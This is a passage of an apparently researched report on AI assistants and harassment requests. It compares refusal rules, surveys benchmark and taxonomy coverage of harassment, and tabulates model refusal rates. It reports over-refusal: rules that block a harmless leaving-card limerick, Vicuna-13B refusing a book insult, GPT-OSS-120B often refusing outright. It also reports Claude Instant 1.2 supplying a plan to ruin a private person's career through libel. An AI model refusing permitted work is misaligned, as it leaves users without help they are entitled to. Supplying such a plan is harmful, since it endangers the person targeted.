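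The all-three rule gives either the worst result in the table or the best on the same requests, depending on how the assistant treats unknown features. If the assistant treats them as absent, it writes everything, including the daily taunts, because it never has good evidence about power.

If the assistant treats unknown features as present, it refuses every hostile request about a real person unless the user supplies a fact that rules out one of the features. It helps with the angry letter only because the employee mentions that he is junior. Suppose a tenth user asks for a teasing limerick for a colleague's leaving card and says nothing about either person. The assistant can't tell whether any of the three features is present, so it refuses. Most people who ask for help with a joke about a colleague don't describe the office hierarchy first, so they would find this assistant very frustrating.

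The all-three rule can also allow requests that the assistant should refuse. If the streamer has a million followers, the imbalance of power favours the streamer, so the assistant has to write all 200 insults. It also has to write them if planned acts don't count as repetition.

Taken literally, the any-one rule would stop a head teacher from getting help with a kind note to a pupil, because the head teacher has more power. The rule would therefore have to apply only to hostile content, but then the assistant must first decide what is hostile, which is much of the original problem. Even with that limit, the assistant would have to refuse the comedian simply because the show is on every week.

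A rule that requires intent and a real target is simpler and does slightly better. Its one miss depends on a debatable mark for intent. Asking for a fake confession is arguably evidence of intent by itself, and if the mark changes to "present", the rule makes no mistakes in the left-hand column. But the user might want the confession for a drama class, or for a prank he expects the girl to enjoy, and it would do her the same damage if it reached her teachers, whatever his reason.

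Under the severity rule, the assistant refuses the confession request without having to guess why the user made it. When it gives users the benefit of the doubt, it misses only one request, for a single unkind message that the user could have written himself in two minutes. That mistake is less serious than forging evidence that could get a girl suspended, although each counts as one miss in the table.

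The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other three rules, because developers' policies mostly list things that harm people, and a rule about harm was always likely to match them. The severity rule also relies on the kind of judgement that Bisharat and colleagues' raters disagreed about, so two assistants could both follow it and disagree about the letter.

The nine requests are also not a sample of what people ask for. In OpenAI's 2022 random sample of real traffic, only about 55 of every 10,000 requests were harassment. If a rule caught 1 percent of the other 9,945, the assistant would wrongly refuse about 99 requests, more than the 55 that were harassment. A developer choosing between these rules should therefore give the right-hand column a lot of weight.

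### What do refusal benchmarks count as harassment?

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of requests, usually harmful ones, that researchers give to different models to count how many each refuses. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten requests for each of 44 kinds of harm. It describes harassment as "behaviors that threaten, harass, or invade the privacy of individuals", and treats personal insults, threats and libel as separate kinds. The daily taunts would probably count as personal insults and the fake confession as libel, so we would learn little about how a model handles either from its harassment score.

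Xie and colleagues also list the categories in earlier datasets. HarmBench has one called "Harassment & Bullying", and a smaller set called MaliciousInstruct has one for cyberbullying. Three others combine harassment with hate, discrimination or violence. A model could score fairly well in a combined category by refusing racist requests, even if it complied with every request to taunt a boy about his weight.

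Some widely used safety taxonomies, which are lists of the harms that a classifier, benchmark or policy covers, have no harassment category. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compares 17 safety taxonomies. Harassment is not among the 14 categories of Llama Guard, Meta's moderation classifier, or the 12 categories of AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Both cover hate, defamation and privacy. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, which lists violent domestic abuse and non-sexual child abuse as crimes.

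Llama Guard's definition of defamation covers false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation, so it fits the fake confession. The taunts, the cruel message and the 200 insults fit none of its categories unless they also contain something like a threat or an attack on the target's religion. A model could write all three and still get a perfect score from a developer who tested only these categories.

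Other researchers inherit the same gaps. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven. It merges hate and defamation into one category for attacks on an identifiable target, which can be a group or "a real, named person". This resembles the "real target" half of the intent rule, but a named person is covered only if defamed, so a cruel remark that is true falls outside the category.

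*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from public rules instead, as the earlier benchmark AIR-Bench did. It takes 204 safety provisions from guidelines in places including the European Union, the United States and China, and turns them into 84 labels. The labels include sexual harassment, defamation and doxxing (exposing someone's private details), but not bullying or harassment in general.

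None of the harassment definitions that Egal and Taskin quote mentions repetition or an imbalance of power. The taxonomies come closest to addressing power through age, in some categories that cover adults who use AI to manipulate or extort minors. Intent gets slightly more attention. ShieldGemma, a moderation classifier from Google, covers "malicious, intimidating, bullying, or abusive content targeting another individual". But YAIR, a taxonomy of risks to young people, includes people who use AI to harm others unintentionally.

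Google uses more than one definition of harassment. In the safety filters for its Gemini models, harassment means negative or harmful comments about "identity and/or protected attributes". Taunts about a boy's weight would count as harassment under ShieldGemma's definition but apparently not under the filters' definition.

These lists may leave out repetition and power because most of their categories describe the model's output, and an output alone seldom reveals either feature. Of the 144 category definitions that Egal and Taskin could classify, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe what the user intends, and 15 describe the user's own condition. A test request might still mention that the user mocks someone every day, but researchers couldn't tell from the model's score whether that detail made any difference. To find out, they would need pairs of requests that are identical except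 for one feature.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a better definition of harassment might not improve benchmarks much. They had three language models judge whether 236 responses were safe, and compared the judgments with those of human experts. With a one-line instruction, the models' judgments matched the experts' 81 to 87 percent of the time. Adding the full definition and rules for the relevant kind of harm hardly changed the match rate, and two of the three models did very slightly worse.

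A list of criteria written for each request, including exceptions for things that should not count as unsafe, raised agreement to between 89 and 95 percent. For the daily taunts, one criterion might be whether the response contains a line the user could say to the boy, with an exception for advice on how to stop. The responses covered many kinds of harm, so the effect on harassment could be different. But a developer who wants consistent decisions might do better to write many worked examples than to perfect one definition.

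### How often do models refuse?

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on requests sorted by type of harm. The models most often refused requests classed as harassment, sexual crimes or crimes involving children, fulfilling only about 9 to 11 percent of them on average. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included Claude 2, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Harassment, like every other category, had only ten requests, so a single answer changed a model's score for it by ten percentage points.

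None of the 2026 studies discussed here gives a separate refusal rate for harassment. The closest figures come from *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which put 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including 13 requests about defamation and 24 about hate. The table shows four of the newer models, with GPT-4o for comparison. Its last column shows how many refusals, across all kinds of requests, also gave the user something safer.

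| Model | Refused defamation | Refused hate | Refusals that supplied an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3 | 83% | 87% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 65% | 67% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 42% | 83% | 7% |

The models differed far more in how often they refused defamation than in how often they refused hate. Gemini refused 17 percent of the defamation requests, or only about two. The figures leave out requests that a company's systems blocked before the model could reply, including nearly a tenth of those sent to Gemini and Grok. Users may therefore have got somewhat less of what they asked for than the table suggests. The samples are also small, and the companies have since released newer models.

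The test may have included no requests for plain harassment. The researchers took most of their requests from Xie and colleagues' benchmark, but kept only those that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, which removed 87 of the original 440. Since Llama Guard has no category for harassment, requests for ordinary taunts were probably more likely than most to be removed.

There is even less evidence about over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of over-refusal, used OpenAI's definition of harassment to sort its requests, with an exception for people who only want to understand a subject. That exception would cover a pupil who asks why children bully each other, but not a novelist who wants dialogue for a bully.

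*You Shouldn't Have Asked* reproduces a few older responses that show how badly models could get this wrong. Vicuna-13B refused to insult somebody with an unusual name, although the user said it was for a book. Claude Instant 1.2 declined to explain why the president was "so damn stupid", but it supplied a plan when someone asked how to ruin a private person's career with libel or slander. Each of these is a single answer from an old model, but the two from Claude Instant show that counting refusals alone would have been misleading.

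Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model which refused everything would look safest on their benchmark. Li and colleagues address this by scoring usefulness from 0 to 3 alongside safety. GPT-OSS-120B gave few unsafe responses but scored below 1.5 on usefulness for most kinds of harm, often because it refused outright. Qwen3.6-27B was also fairly safe and scored above 2, so by this measure a model can be both safe and useful. But every request in the benchmark is supposed to be harmful, so a low usefulness score doesn't show that the model would also refuse the junior employee's letter.

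### Between helping and refusing

The four rules above cover only helping and refusing, but an assistant can also do part of what the user wants. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec allowed for this by calling for "refusal or safe completion" in response to some harmful instructions.

Suppose a woman wants to tell her former partner that he is pathetic, that his own brother can't stand him and that he must stop turning up at her work. Only the last part needs saying, so the assistant could write, "Do not come to my workplace again. I will not reply to further messages," and explain that it has left out the insults. She can add them back, but the short version gives him less to argue with and would look better if she later had to show it to the police.

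The assistant should say what it has changed. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* mentions that models sometimes silently reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one. A user who got a mild message without explanation might think the assistant had misunderstood her, and ask again more forcefully.

Suppose the request comes instead from the man who keeps turning up. She has told him to leave her alone, and he wants his angry message turned into a polite one that asks for a last conversation. The assistant can remove the cruelty, but she would still be hearing from him after telling him to stop. If he has mentioned that she asked him not to write, the assistant should refuse to write even the polite version, because repetition matters more here than the severity of the words.

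Partial help works better for some of the remaining requests than for others. For the man who asked for 200 insults, the assistant could write one comment explaining what he disliked about the stream. A fake confession has no milder version, because the harm comes from attributing words to the girl that she didn't say. If the user saw her take something, the assistant could help him write down what he saw for a teacher.

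Models rarely do only part of a harmful task. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, about 4 percent of responses partly complied, while 17 percent complied in full. Models were much more likely to refuse and do something else instead. About 39 percent of refusals supplied a safer alternative, and 55 percent offered one or suggested another topic, with some doing both. Among OpenAI's models, the share of refusals that supplied an alternative rose from 7 percent for GPT-4o to 66 percent for GPT-5, then fell to 39 percent for GPT-5.3.

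Users seem to prefer such responses. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, in which people found brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones. Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people disliked unexplained direct refusals more than responses that gave safe general information but withheld the harmful details.

These studies show how users feel about a response, but a harassment policy is meant to protect the people who would receive the messages. None of the studies asked those people. They also don't show whether users send the firm message, add the insults back or find another assistant. The figures for alternatives show how often models supplied one, but not whether it was any good.

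Some benchmarks give no extra credit for a good alternative. Xie and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains nothing that directly assists with the harmful request, so a well-written firm message and a curt "no" get the same score. Li and colleagues, however, give a bare refusal 1 out of 3 for usefulness, and a better response can score higher.

There is also little evidence about how assistants treat users who want to be less cruel. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* removed requests to rewrite offensive text more respectfully because they were benign, so it didn't test whether models refuse them. Someone might paste in a furious draft and ask the assistant to make it civil. The draft would contain the insults that a moderation classifier looks for. Egal and Taskin point out that the classifiers they examined exist to block, filter or refuse, so a flag could stop the user from sending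 something kinder.

A question is sometimes the most useful thing an assistant can add to a refusal. Egal and Taskin wrote five messages in which an invented child hints at being in trouble or at a friend's abuse, and sent them to six chat systems, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. All six recognised the harm when the child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. They did much worse when the child mentioned her own situation in passing. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

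Those messages were not about school bullying, but the same thing could easily happen with the daily taunts. Suppose the user adds that he is sick of the other boy hitting him at lunch. The assistant still shouldn't write the taunts, which might get him hit again, but it could ask what has been happening between them. OpenAI's 2025 rule against asking about intent wouldn't prevent that question, because the assistant would already have decided to refuse and would be asking in order to help him.
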